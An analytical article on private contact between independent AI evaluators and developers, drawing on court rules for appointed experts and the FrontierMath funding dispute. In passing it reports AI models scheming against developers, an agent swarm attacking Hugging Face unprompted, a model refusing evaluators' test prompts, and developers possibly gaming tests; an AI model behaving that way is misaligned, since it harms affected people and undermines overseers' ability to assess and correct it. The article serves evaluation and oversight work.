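# Private communications between independent AI evaluators and developers

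## What evaluators and developers discuss in private

An independent evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests its models or examines its safety practices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent example, is a nonprofit that assesses the risks of the most advanced models. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly undermines its developer to pursue goals nobody intended.

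Independent evaluators depend on private contact with developers, the companies that train AI models. They negotiate contracts, ask engineers how a system works, send drafts for comment and sometimes talk in confidence with individual employees. Little of this becomes public, although it affects how far readers can trust the final evaluation.

### Why public information falls short

In the simplest kind of evaluation, researchers give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking on tasks that nobody assigned. Some evaluators review a company's safety procedures instead of its models. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a developer may add safeguards or postpone a release because of the results.

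Anyone with an account can run some of these tests on a released model, but it may not behave like the underlying model. Several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the model refused some test prompts and passed others to an older, less capable model, so even professional testers could not easily tell which system had answered.

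The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what an evaluator may need beyond ordinary use of a model. A version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests helps the evaluator find the upper limit of a dangerous capability. The evaluator also needs some proof that the company did not swap versions between test and release, to know that the results apply to the product people use. Evaluators may also need to know what was in the training data to interpret a result. For example, GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a package for making figures in documents, but the feat looks less remarkable if the training data already held many animals drawn that way, which an outsider cannot check.

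Developers publish a "system card" with many new models, but NPR found that details of how testers reached their results can be sparse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety evidence: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company instead offers evaluators private access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Readers therefore have to trust evaluators about much of the evidence they cannot see.

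### From first contact to publication

Evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for how they work with developers or what their reports include, so practice varies. Even so, evaluations typically follow similar steps.

Evaluators and developers first negotiate the engagement terms, the written agreement that fixes an evaluator's access, confidentiality duties, payment and right to publish. They exchange proposals about which model to test, for how long, and who sees the report first. A single term can matter a lot, as it did when SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. By SecureBio's own account, OpenAI agreed to five business days, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit but ended up with four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least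 20.

The evaluator then gets access to the model, usually through an API, which lets the evaluator's software send requests to the model on the developer's servers. The developer may also grant extras such as free credits, higher usage limits or permission to fine-tune the model. Every test question passes through the developer's systems, so the developer could record it. Some companies offer certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get this, or whether anyone could verify it.

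During testing, the evaluator has questions for the developer's staff, such as why the model stopped halfway through a task or whether its training included similar problems. Staff may answer through an authorised channel, meaning one that the developer has approved for talking to an evaluator. Getting answers is easier for an embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the developer with some of the access its employees have. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists speaking directly to employees among the things such access allows.

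An evaluator may show a draft of its report to the developer, whose staff can correct errors, supply missing context and mark passages they want removed. Redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication, usually happens at the developer's request. For example, a company might ask an evaluator to delete the amount of computing power used in a training run. Such requests cause disputes because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. In Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and companies describes disputes of this kind.

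Editorial control goes further than redaction because it lets a developer decide what a published evaluation says. Anthropic has this power over evaluators at the lowest of its three levels of access, who need its approval to publish. METR, at the highest level, does not need approval, but Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions.

Some evaluators post full reports on their own websites, while other results appear in the developer's system card. Evaluators and developers may also negotiate the publication date. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers agree to timely publication and to openness about redactions and limits on access.

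### Four kinds of exchange

Evaluators and developers have four kinds of private conversations: contract negotiations, technical explanations, comments on draft findings, and candid talks with individual employees. Each kind can improve an evaluation or bias it in its own way.

Evaluators must negotiate a contract before they get any access. The effect of these negotiations on the findings is easy to overlook because they take place before any testing. A short testing period or a narrow scope rules out some discoveries, even if nobody pressures the evaluator to change the report. Developers also negotiate from a stronger position. Evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, so, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, a company that dislikes the proposed terms can walk away. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have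 all the bargaining power".

An evaluator that hopes for another contract next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. This is a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, personal or career interest that could bias an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does. For example, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and Accenture also has a business relationship with the company to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms. Nonprofits have milder conflicts. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of their products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship".

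Technical explanation keeps an evaluator from testing a model badly and misreading the result. In 2023 Anthropic staff wrote about an audit of one of their models by ARC, the organisation now known as METR. After seeing the final report, they realised that they could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues quote this serious argument for collaboration, although it counts against their own position. They answer that developers could give evaluators more access and information without monitoring their work. Evaluators would then waste some time rediscovering what the company already knew, but the independence may be worth it. Close collaboration also has a less visible drawback, because people who learn about a system from its makers may adopt the makers' view of which failures are worth looking for.

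Developers know their own systems well, so their comments on draft findings catch mistakes. But their corrections are likely to favour them, because they have much more reason to contest a finding that is too harsh than to point out one that is too kind. Anthropic's remark about ARC was an exception, but it came after the final report. After several rounds of accurate corrections, a report can end up more favourable than the evidence supports, and readers who see only the final version can't tell whether this has happened.

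Evaluators learn things from candid conversations with employees that company documents leave out, especially whether staff follow the documented procedures. METR has asked developers to allow private staff interviews, presumably because people speak differently when a manager is listening. But a single employee may have a grievance or incomplete information, and if the evaluator has to hide who spoke, readers cannot judge the source for themselves.

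METR has disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the systems assurance consultancy Adelard, doubts that the field can avoid this, because people with the right expertise will usually have met. A friend at a company may tell an evaluator things that an official contact would not, but the evaluator may also be slower to publish something that would hurt that friend.

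### What each side has reason to keep secret

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict using sets. Let P_M be the information that the developer (the "model owner") wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the developer. If P_M and R_E overlap, there is a privacy problem. Similarly, let P_E be the information that the evaluator wants to keep from the developer, and R_M the information that the developer needs from the evaluator. If P_E and R_M also overlap, the problem is mutual. Information here includes assurances, such as a guarantee that nobody has copied the test questions.

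Developers keep a model's weights private because a thief could use these numbers, which training produces, to run the model. They also protect the details of the model's design and training, which competitors could copy, and the training data, which may contain personal information or expose the company to copyright claims. Developers have reason to hide how their safeguards work as well, since an attacker who knows this can get around them more easily.

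Evaluators need to protect their unpublished tests. If the questions leak into a model's training data, a high score no longer shows that the model can solve new problems. To avoid such leaks, the makers of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark unconnected with the auditor ARC, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept their fully private set off the company's servers. Tests on subjects such as cyberattacks may also contain material that is itself dangerous.

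Evaluation methods need protection for a similar reason. Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and changed how the emission controls worked at other times. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

A developer wants to know that an evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling confidential material securely. The easiest way to check is to watch what the evaluator does, but this reveals the evaluator's test questions, which the developer has no obvious need to read. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who could see everything and vouch for each side to the other. They also discuss cryptography and secure hardware, though an early demonstration of the hardware approach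 still exposed the model's design to the evaluator.

Their case rests on incentives. They claim only that these conflicts arise in some plausible circumstances, and they give no example of a developer training on an evaluator's confidential tests. They were also writing about evaluators who worked from outside the company. Reuters reports that METR's six embedded staff at Anthropic use company hardware and offices. This lets them see far more of the company and probably lets the company see more of them.

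Employees have secrets of their own, which the paper overlooks by treating the developer as a single actor with a single set of secrets. An engineer who tells an evaluator that the company skipped a safety check may be risking a job, and so needs to keep the conversation from the employer. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and two of them said publicly that they believed the reason was their communication with evaluators, while OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information (CNBC, 2026). An authorised channel that the company can monitor protects the company's secrets while exposing the employee's.

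### The pledges of September 2026

These discussions concerned a fairly small group of people until 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. In it, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

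Amodei gave two reasons for urgency. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, without being instructed to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal in a post on X and said his company would also adopt employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

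When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September, it acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings. There was also no settled system for funding them. The methods were unsettled too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, since companies rarely make claims about risk in a form that anyone can cleanly check.

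AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that, on the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. Under these conditions, an evaluator should not belong to a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture's other work for Anthropic may conflict with the second condition, depending on what counts as significant.

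Because there was no standard, the companies and the evaluators had to settle such questions in private contract talks. Meanwhile, the largest US developers promised in a voluntary White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. By November, Amodei was proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that embedded evaluators be a principle for legislation. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors that month. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the access fell short of what Altman had promised.

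## Court-appointed experts and their rules on private contact

Judges faced a similar problem long before AI companies did. When a lawsuit depends on medicine, engineering or accounting, each side usually hires its own expert, and a judge or jury with no training in the subject has to choose between them. A US federal judge can instead appoint an expert who owes duties to the court and not to either side.

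Like an independent evaluator, a court-appointed expert has to learn from people with a stake in the answer and report to people who cannot easily check the findings. Courts therefore worry about ex parte communication, which is contact between a judge or neutral expert and one party without the other parties present. Lawyers also use the term when a judge and an appointed expert talk without any of the parties present.

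### The American rules

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs how courts appoint experts. The online guide *Rule 706* reprints notes in which the rule's drafters complained of "the practice of shopping for experts" and "the venality of some experts".

The process starts when a party asks for an expert or the judge proposes one. Under the current wording in CustomsMobile's *Rule 706. Court-Appointed Expert Witnesses*, the judge may order the parties to "show cause" why the court should not appoint anyone, which gives them a chance to object. The judge may also ask them for nominations, and can appoint someone both sides accept or someone else, as long as the person agrees to serve.

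Next, the judge instructs the expert, either in writing, with a copy filed at the court, or at a conference that the parties can join, so both sides know what the expert's task is. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993), a study for the federal courts' research agency, describes a judge who asked the parties to propose instructions and then wrote the final version. Careful wording matters because a term can have different meanings in engineering and law. In a patent case, an expert testified that two devices were "functionally equivalent", and the appeal court explained that he had not applied the legal test for infringement.

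The expert must tell the parties about any findings. Any party can then question the expert under oath before trial, in a deposition. The judge or any party can call the expert to testify, and every party may cross-examine the expert, including the one that called them.

The judge also sets the fee. In most civil cases the parties pay it in shares that the judge decides, while public funds cover it in criminal cases and claims for property that the government has taken. Even when the parties pay, neither side can offer more for a favorable report or withhold payment after an unfavorable one. Cecil and Willging found that problems with payment often hindered appointments, especially when one side could not afford to contribute.

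Rule 706 does not mention ex parte communication. A committee of the American Bar Association suggested banning private contact between a party and the appointed expert, but the drafters left the ban out.

Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is more explicit. It covers special masters, whom judges appoint to do part of the court's work, such as calculating complicated damages. According to OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 53*, the judge must state in the appointing order when, if ever, the master may communicate ex parte with the court or a party, and which materials the master must preserve and file as a record. The judge has to settle these questions before the work begins, when nobody knows which side a private conversation might help.

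The proposed master must also give the judge a sworn statement disclosing any ground for disqualification, such as a financial interest in the case. If there is one, the appointment can go ahead only if the parties waive the objection and the court approves, according to Justia's *Rule 53*.

The rules are looser for an expert whom one side hires. Since 2010, Rule 26(b)(4)(C) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has protected most communications between a party's lawyer and an expert who must write a report for the case. The opposing side can still obtain three kinds of information from them:

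- what the expert is paid for the study or testimony
- facts or data that the lawyer supplied and the expert considered
- assumptions that the lawyer supplied and the expert relied on

A companion provision protects drafts of the expert's report. Before the change, opponents could often demand drafts and messages, so lawyers and experts worked to avoid putting anything in writing. Courts can tolerate the secrecy because everyone knows which side hired the expert, and the other side can cross-examine them.

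### What judges did in practice

Cecil and Willging sent questionnaires to all 537 active federal district judges, and 431 replied. Only 86 had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and just over half of those had done so only once. The researchers then interviewed 68 of these judges by telephone.

Judges almost always followed the rule on instructions. The study found only two cases in which a judge had instructed an expert without the parties present. One was an emergency on the day of trial, and in the other the expert was helping to divide a settlement fund, so there was no real contest.

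Later conversations were much less formal. More than half of the judges who answered the question had communicated directly with an expert without the parties present. About half kept to practical matters, such as the expert's availability. One judge told the parties that he would have dinner with the expert the night before trial, that they were welcome to come, and that nobody was to discuss the case.

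The others sought technical advice. One judge asked the expert to check a draft opinion for technical errors. In another case, an expert sat beside the judge throughout a long trial and discussed the evidence with him during breaks. The parties had agreed to this but never learned what the two said. A judge who had restricted private contact regretted it because he had needed someone to teach him the subject one to one.

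Some judges compromised. One talked privately with the expert but kept a record and gave the parties the exact content, so they could correct a mistake or answer an argument. The judge could still learn most of what a fully private conversation would have taught, though both people presumably spoke more carefully.

Contact between experts and parties was also common, and about half of the judges who responded allowed it. A doctor cannot properly examine an injured person in front of the other side's lawyers, so the usual practice was to hold the examination in private and send everyone the report. In another case, an expert had to see a product's secret ingredients, so the judge and parties arranged for the manufacturer's representative to disclose the ingredients and discuss nothing else.

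Cecil and Willging thought some of the other private meetings were merely convenient. One judge let an expert speak directly with officers at an institution to get the fullest account of its conditions. Another let an expert ask the parties to explain entries in their financial records. The researchers saw no reason to exclude the other side from these meetings. They warned that if an expert collects evidence this way, the absent party may have a right to attend or at least to respond to the evidence.

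These figures come from judges' accounts of their own conduct, and a losing party might have remembered the arrangement differently. The researchers did not systematically ask whether the parties had consented, and sometimes inferred consent from a lack of objections.

### Two judges removed from their cases

*In the Matter of James R. Edgar* (1996), usually known as *Edgar v. K.L.*, is a decision by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in a lawsuit over Illinois's mental health system. The trial judge had appointed three experts, with the parties' consent, to investigate the state's institutions. The experts could meet patients and state employees without lawyers present, because otherwise they could not have collected reliable data.

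The experts also began meeting the judge in private. He described the meetings as administrative and "social", but the state later obtained a detailed agenda for one of them. At that three-and-a-half-hour meeting, the experts previewed their conclusions and tried to persuade the judge that their methods were sound. When the state tried to find out more, he blocked its subpoenas and claimed a "judicial privilege".

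The appeal court removed him for two reasons. First, federal law disqualifies a judge who has "personal knowledge" of disputed facts. Information from a hearing does not count, because it enters the record and the parties can challenge it, but these briefings were off the record. The court compared them to the judge touring a mental institution undercover. Second, the law disqualifies a judge whose impartiality a reasonable observer might question. The judge seemed to have already approved the experts' methods, which the state could have challenged at trial.

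The plaintiffs argued that the parties had agreed to private meetings. An early draft of the appointing order would have let the panel communicate with the judge at any time without lawyers, but the final version omitted that sentence. The court added that even real consent could not have cured the problem of personal knowledge, because the statute does not let parties waive it.

The experts lost their court-appointed status too. Advocacy groups and lawyers for other people suing the state had secretly sent them material. One expert had written to ask the judge to delay releasing the report so that the panel could first meet newspaper editorial boards. The appeal court let the new judge decide whether the plaintiffs could still use the panel as their own witnesses.

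The Third Circuit's *In re Kensington International* (2004) involved advisers who also had a conflict of interest. Judge Alfred Wolin was overseeing the bankruptcies of five companies facing huge numbers of asbestos claims. He knew little about asbestos litigation and appointed five advisers to help him. Two of them, David Gross and Judson Hamlin, were also representing future asbestos claimants in a sixth bankruptcy, which raised many of the same legal issues. A ruling for claimants in Wolin's cases could therefore help their own clients.

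At the start, Wolin told the parties that he would treat any objection to his meeting lawyers privately as waived, and promised to hold such meetings "sparingly". The advisers' fee applications later showed more than 325 hours of private meetings with lawyers, many over restaurant meals. At one meeting with the judge and his advisers, a plaintiffs' lawyer called an expert who had worked for one of the companies "a charlatan". Hamlin drafted opinions for Wolin in each of the five cases.

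Wolin defended the meetings by saying that every side could have one and rebut what the others had told him. The appeals court answered that the parties could not rebut claims they had not heard. It also rejected his view that they had consented by staying silent, because a judge needs the parties' affirmative agreement to such meetings.

Hamlin had said he would avoid one issue that overlapped with his other work, the deadline for filing injury claims. He testified that the advisers had not discussed such a deadline, but three other advisers testified that they had discussed it with Wolin. The court pointed out that nobody could police his self-imposed limit. The two men had a motive to slant their advice because of their conflict of interest, and an opportunity to do so in the private meetings.

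The court found no sign that Wolin was actually biased, but it removed him from the three cases in which the parties had sought his recusal, because a reasonable person might doubt his impartiality. Wolin had wanted appearances judged from the viewpoint of someone experienced in such bankruptcies. The court used an ordinary layperson's viewpoint instead, because insiders get used to conflicts that would trouble anyone else. It also held that Wolin should have disclosed the advisers' other roles, because he knew about them and was best placed to do so. *3rd Circuit orders recusal in asbestos bankruptcies* reports that the judges split two to one. Both that article and the American Bankruptcy Institute's *District Court Judge Disqualified from Asbestos-related Bankruptcy Cases* report that Wolin soon announced his retirement.

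Private contact with a court-appointed expert does not always disqualify a judge. In *Jackson v. Fort Stanton Hosp. and Training School* (1990), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, plaintiffs objected that the judge had communicated ex parte with a court-appointed expert. The court saw no reasonable doubt about the judge's impartiality and refused to disqualify him. The Third Circuit has said that a judge may consult a disinterested expert privately if the parties learn who the expert is and what the advice was, and have a chance to respond.

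### The breast-implant panel and the English joint expert

A conflict can also surface after the experts have done their work. In the 1990s, thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming the implants had caused immune diseases. Judge Sam Pointer, who managed the federal cases, appointed four scientists to assess the evidence. Most earlier court panels had instead helped judges understand the issues or work out reorganisation plans, according to *Court-Appointed Expert Panels* (1998).

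The scientists reported in 1998 that they had found no convincing evidence of a link. Lawyers for the women then challenged one of the four over his financial ties to Bristol-Myers Squibb, one of the companies in the litigation. Pointer let the panel's evidence stand. Discarding it would have wasted two years of work by all four scientists.

An early declaration of interests makes such disputes less likely, but it cannot cover ties formed later. In the asbestos cases, Gross took on his conflicting role within a month of his appointment as an adviser, so a declaration on his first day would not have included it.

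English courts often have both sides instruct a single joint expert instead of rival experts. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) tells those choosing any expert to make sure beforehand that the expert has no potential conflict of interest. According to the Expert Witness Institute's *Podcast Episode 29*, the sides normally split a joint expert's fee equally, and the expert should make sure that all parties receive copies of correspondence.

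The Court of Appeal decided the leading case on private contact, Peet v Mid-Kent Healthcare Trust, in 2001. A child born with severe disabilities was suing a health trust, which had agreed to pay 95% of full liability. According to Law Gazette's *Medical negligence*, the two sides then had to jointly instruct seven non-medical experts to help work out the amount. The child's lawyers wanted to meet these experts without the trust.

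The claimants' side argued that having the trust's solicitors present would inhibit and traumatise the claimants. Lord Woolf, who led the court, rejected the argument, according to isurv's *Cases*. Another judge, Lord Justice Simon Brown, asked when one party should have sole access to a joint expert without the other's consent, and his answer was "never", according to Law Gazette's *Personal injury law*. If the parties cannot agree on a joint meeting, they can send written questions and get written answers, according to isurv's summary of a similar case, Smith v Stephens.

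Expert Evidence's *MP v Mid Kent Healthcare NHS Trust* reports that the court wanted an open process in which both parties would know all the information. Openness is especially important in England because a joint expert's report normally becomes the evidence without cross-examination, according to Litigation Letter's *Joint Single Experts*. If one side influenced the expert in private, the other might never have a chance to expose it.

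### Which rules would work for AI evaluators

An evaluator's private talks with a developer are more like the proposed meeting in Peet than the judge's meetings in Edgar. The developer is a party with an interest in the result, and the evaluator is the neutral expert. The missing party is the public, meaning the people who may use the model or be harmed by it.

AI evaluators could hardly work if they followed Peet literally. They could not ask an engineer why a test had failed unless someone representing the public joined the call, and nobody has that role. A regulator or a rival evaluator could fill it in some cases, but neither would have the direct personal stake that makes an opposing party pay attention.

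Courts can also work under a stricter rule because they have other ways to get information. A judge can order a company to hand over documents or make a witness answer questions under oath. An evaluator has no such powers, so it learns less if it refuses private contact. Banning that contact might protect the evaluator's independence but leave it with little worth reporting.

AI evaluators also have no judge to set their fees. Court-appointed experts have less reason than evaluators to think about repeat business, since most of the judges in Cecil and Willging's survey had never appointed one and many of the others had done so only once. To make evaluators less dependent on them, developers could pay into a common fund that someone else controlled, much as payment and rotation rules try to make accountants less dependent on clients. But that would require an outside body with a judge's power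 to appoint evaluators.

Several court rules can work without an opposing party or a judge. Evaluators and developers could copy Rule 53 by writing down in advance who may talk privately, about what, and what record they will keep. If they published these terms, readers could compare them with what happened later. In Edgar, the appeal court could tell that nobody had authorised the secret briefings partly because it had the appointing order and an earlier draft of that order.

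The record would have to cover what was said as well as the time spent. The advisers' bills in Kensington showed hundreds of hours of private meetings, but not what anyone had said in them. An evaluator could record each technical explanation that affected a finding and the name or role of the person who gave it. When an explanation involved a trade secret, the two sides could limit that conversation to the secret, as the manufacturer did with its ingredients, and the evaluator could publish a general description.

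Rule 26(b)(4)(C) suggests a minimum standard for disclosure. Even an expert paid by one side to help it win must reveal the fee, the facts the lawyer supplied and the assumptions the lawyer asked for. An evaluator that calls itself independent should find it hard to justify telling readers less. For example, if a developer tells an evaluator to assume that thieves cannot steal the model, readers need to know that the evaluator did not test this. OpenAI's attestation rule would reveal some of the supplied facts, because the company formally confirms them for the evaluator to publish.

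The Third Circuit's approach to conflicts also works outside court. The test would be whether an outsider who knew the facts would doubt the evaluator's judgement, because people in the field may see nothing strange in friendships or shared offices between evaluators and AI company staff. The evaluator should disclose such ties without waiting for someone to discover them, and should update the disclosure when the ties change.

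Consent is harder to adapt to AI evaluation. In court, each party can agree to private contact because it knows what it is giving up. A developer and an evaluator can agree to keep their communications secret, but they cannot consent on behalf of the public, so their engagement contract does little to show that the arrangement was fair to everyone else.

Draft reports raise the most difficult question. Under Rule 706, all parties receive the expert's findings, whereas an evaluator may show its draft only to the developer. Three of the judges in Cecil and Willging's study let court-appointed experts revise a preliminary report after reading the work of the parties' own experts. But the court-appointed experts heard criticism from both sides, so if one side pressed them to soften a finding, the other would probably press them to strengthen it.

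An evaluator could restore some balance by sending the draft to an outside critic under the same confidentiality terms. It could also publish every comment from the developer, but the developer might then make its important comments by phone, just as lawyers avoided written records before 2010. A better rule would be to publish each change to a finding that followed a developer's comment, along with the reason for the change. The two sides could then argue freely over wording and errors, and readers would still see whether a conclusion had changed.

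### The case for confidential interviews

Private interviews with employees should be treated differently from private meetings with executives. Edgar supports this distinction, because the appeal court accepted the experts' private interviews with patients and staff but condemned their private briefings of the judge.

In Peet, the court did not accept that the claimants' discomfort justified a private meeting with the expert. The ruling doesn't clearly count against private conversations between evaluators and a developer's staff, because the claimants' lawyers would have been at the meeting to advance one side's case. An engineer who tells an evaluator that the company skipped a test is usually not speaking for the company, and may be speaking against it.

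Other courts have been more cautious. Cecil and Willging cite a case in which a special master could interview a government agency's employees, but the parties had a right to notice and could attend. These conditions protect the employer from false or exaggerated claims. At an AI company, though, notice alone could reveal which employee was speaking, particularly if only three people worked on the system.

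An evaluator can partly answer the employer's objection by keeping the source's name confidential while disclosing the allegation. Suppose an engineer says staff approved a model before finishing a required test. The evaluator could ask the company for the test records and the approval date, and ask its managers about the discrepancy without saying what prompted the question. If the records confirm the engineer's account, the report can rely on them. If there are no records, the evaluator can publish the claim as unconfirmed, with the company's answer, or leave it out.

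The evaluator could also publish how many employees it interviewed, how it chose them and whether anyone else from the company was present. Choosing people at random, or speaking to everyone on a small team, would make it harder to guess who had said what and would stop managers from offering only their most loyal staff.

None of this guarantees that an employee is safe. A judge's order allowed the experts in Edgar to interview state employees, and the state could not simply withdraw permission. An evaluator inside an AI company can rely only on its contract and whatever protection the law gives the employee, and should explain both to the employee before the interview.

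## Epoch AI and the undisclosed funding of FrontierMath

In 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, built FrontierMath with money from OpenAI. FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems for comparing AI models. Epoch's contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record on the test. No rule required Epoch to disclose the funding, although even an expert hired by one side in a US lawsuit must disclose the fee.

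### How the funding became public

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch left the problems unpublished to keep them out of training data. The contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or put them into online tools such as Overleaf.

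When Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of its problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch had not mentioned OpenAI in earlier versions, and it did not explain in the new line that OpenAI had provided money or could read the problems.

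In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch who used the name Meemi drew attention to this in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Meemi wrote that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role, and that most had probably expected only Epoch to run the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied in the same discussion. He confirmed the funding, acknowledged that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions, and apologised, writing that the mathematicians "deserved to know who might have access to their work".

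Some critics blamed OpenAI more than Epoch. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quoted Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of AI companies' claims, who wanted OpenAI to reveal its business arrangements with Epoch and whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly.

Jason Rute agreed that Epoch had made a huge mistake but thought people were being too hard on it. In the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) of the community around Lean, a proof-checking language, he pointed out that earlier benchmarks were public, so any company could train on them. But readers knew this and could allow for it, whereas many of them believed that no company had FrontierMath's answers.

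### What Epoch could have told its contributors

Besiroglu wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing its funding source or that OpenAI could see much of the benchmark. Epoch had told only some mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and had not named the company.

Epoch gave a slightly different account in its official statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly.

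The two accounts are compatible if Besiroglu meant that Epoch could not name OpenAI. In that case, the contract explains why contributors never heard the name, but Epoch was responsible for many of them not knowing that there was a sponsor at all. It is less clear whether Epoch could have warned them that an unnamed sponsor would read their solutions.

*AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that Epoch got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation. A contributor could therefore easily assume that a charity was paying. Meemi suggested that many people accept lower pay from such a nonprofit than they would for a project OpenAI had commissioned.

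At least one contributor guessed that OpenAI was involved. In a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, this mathematician recalled thinking that the project had an industry sponsor and that OpenAI was the obvious candidate. They worried that, compared with their other research, the work did less for safety relative to how much it might speed up AI. They drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and later felt that staying had been right. Contributors who didn't guess couldn't consider OpenAI's involvement when deciding whether to stay.

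OpenAI also controlled when Epoch could disclose the funding. Epoch asked for permission before it introduced the benchmark in November but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement, so for about six weeks the public did not know that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. The contract accounts for less of what Epoch left out over the following month, when it had named OpenAI but still had not explained who owned the problems or who could read them.

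### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. According to Epoch's statement, OpenAI could read the questions and solutions for all but a "held-out" set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

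A held-out set lets an evaluator compare a model's score on problems its developer has seen with its score on problems the developer has not seen. If the model does much better on the problems the developer has seen, the developer's access may have helped.

This check did not exist when OpenAI announced o3's score. Besiroglu's reply mentioned a held-out set as if it were ready, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing the set and had not verified o3's 25% score. OpenAI had run the test itself, with access to the answers. Glazer personally believed the score, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it finished its own evaluation.

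Glazer also promised that OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to the held-out problems, the journalist Roger Montti reported. Epoch's official plan was weaker because it withheld only the solutions, and a company that has the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them. But the questions usually reach the developer's servers during a test anyway, so keeping the solutions secret gives longer protection.

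OpenAI could have benefited from such access without training directly on the problems or their answers. Its researchers could have run many versions of a model on the problems and kept the changes that raised the score. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* raises another possibility, that they could have used the problems to check a second model that grades each step of the first one's reasoning. Either use could make the final score a poorer guide to how the model handles new mathematics.

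Some LessWrong users thought this advantage was small because OpenAI could have paid mathematicians to write similar problems. Others replied that very hard, high-quality problems are much scarcer than ordinary training data. Even if OpenAI saved little money, tuning a model on the actual test problems can raise its score more than its mathematical ability, and OpenAI's rivals did not have the same opportunity.

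OpenAI denied using the problems this way. Nat McAleese, one of its employees, wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all" (o1 was an earlier model). This goes further than a promise not to train on the problems. The dates make the denial plausible, since work on the benchmark began around September 2024, according to a forum commenter, only about three months before OpenAI announced o3. But the denial covers only those two models, and outsiders could not check it.

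### The promise that was never in writing

Besiroglu described OpenAI's commitment not to train on the problems as a "verbal agreement". Several readers urged Epoch to get it in writing, and one offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse.

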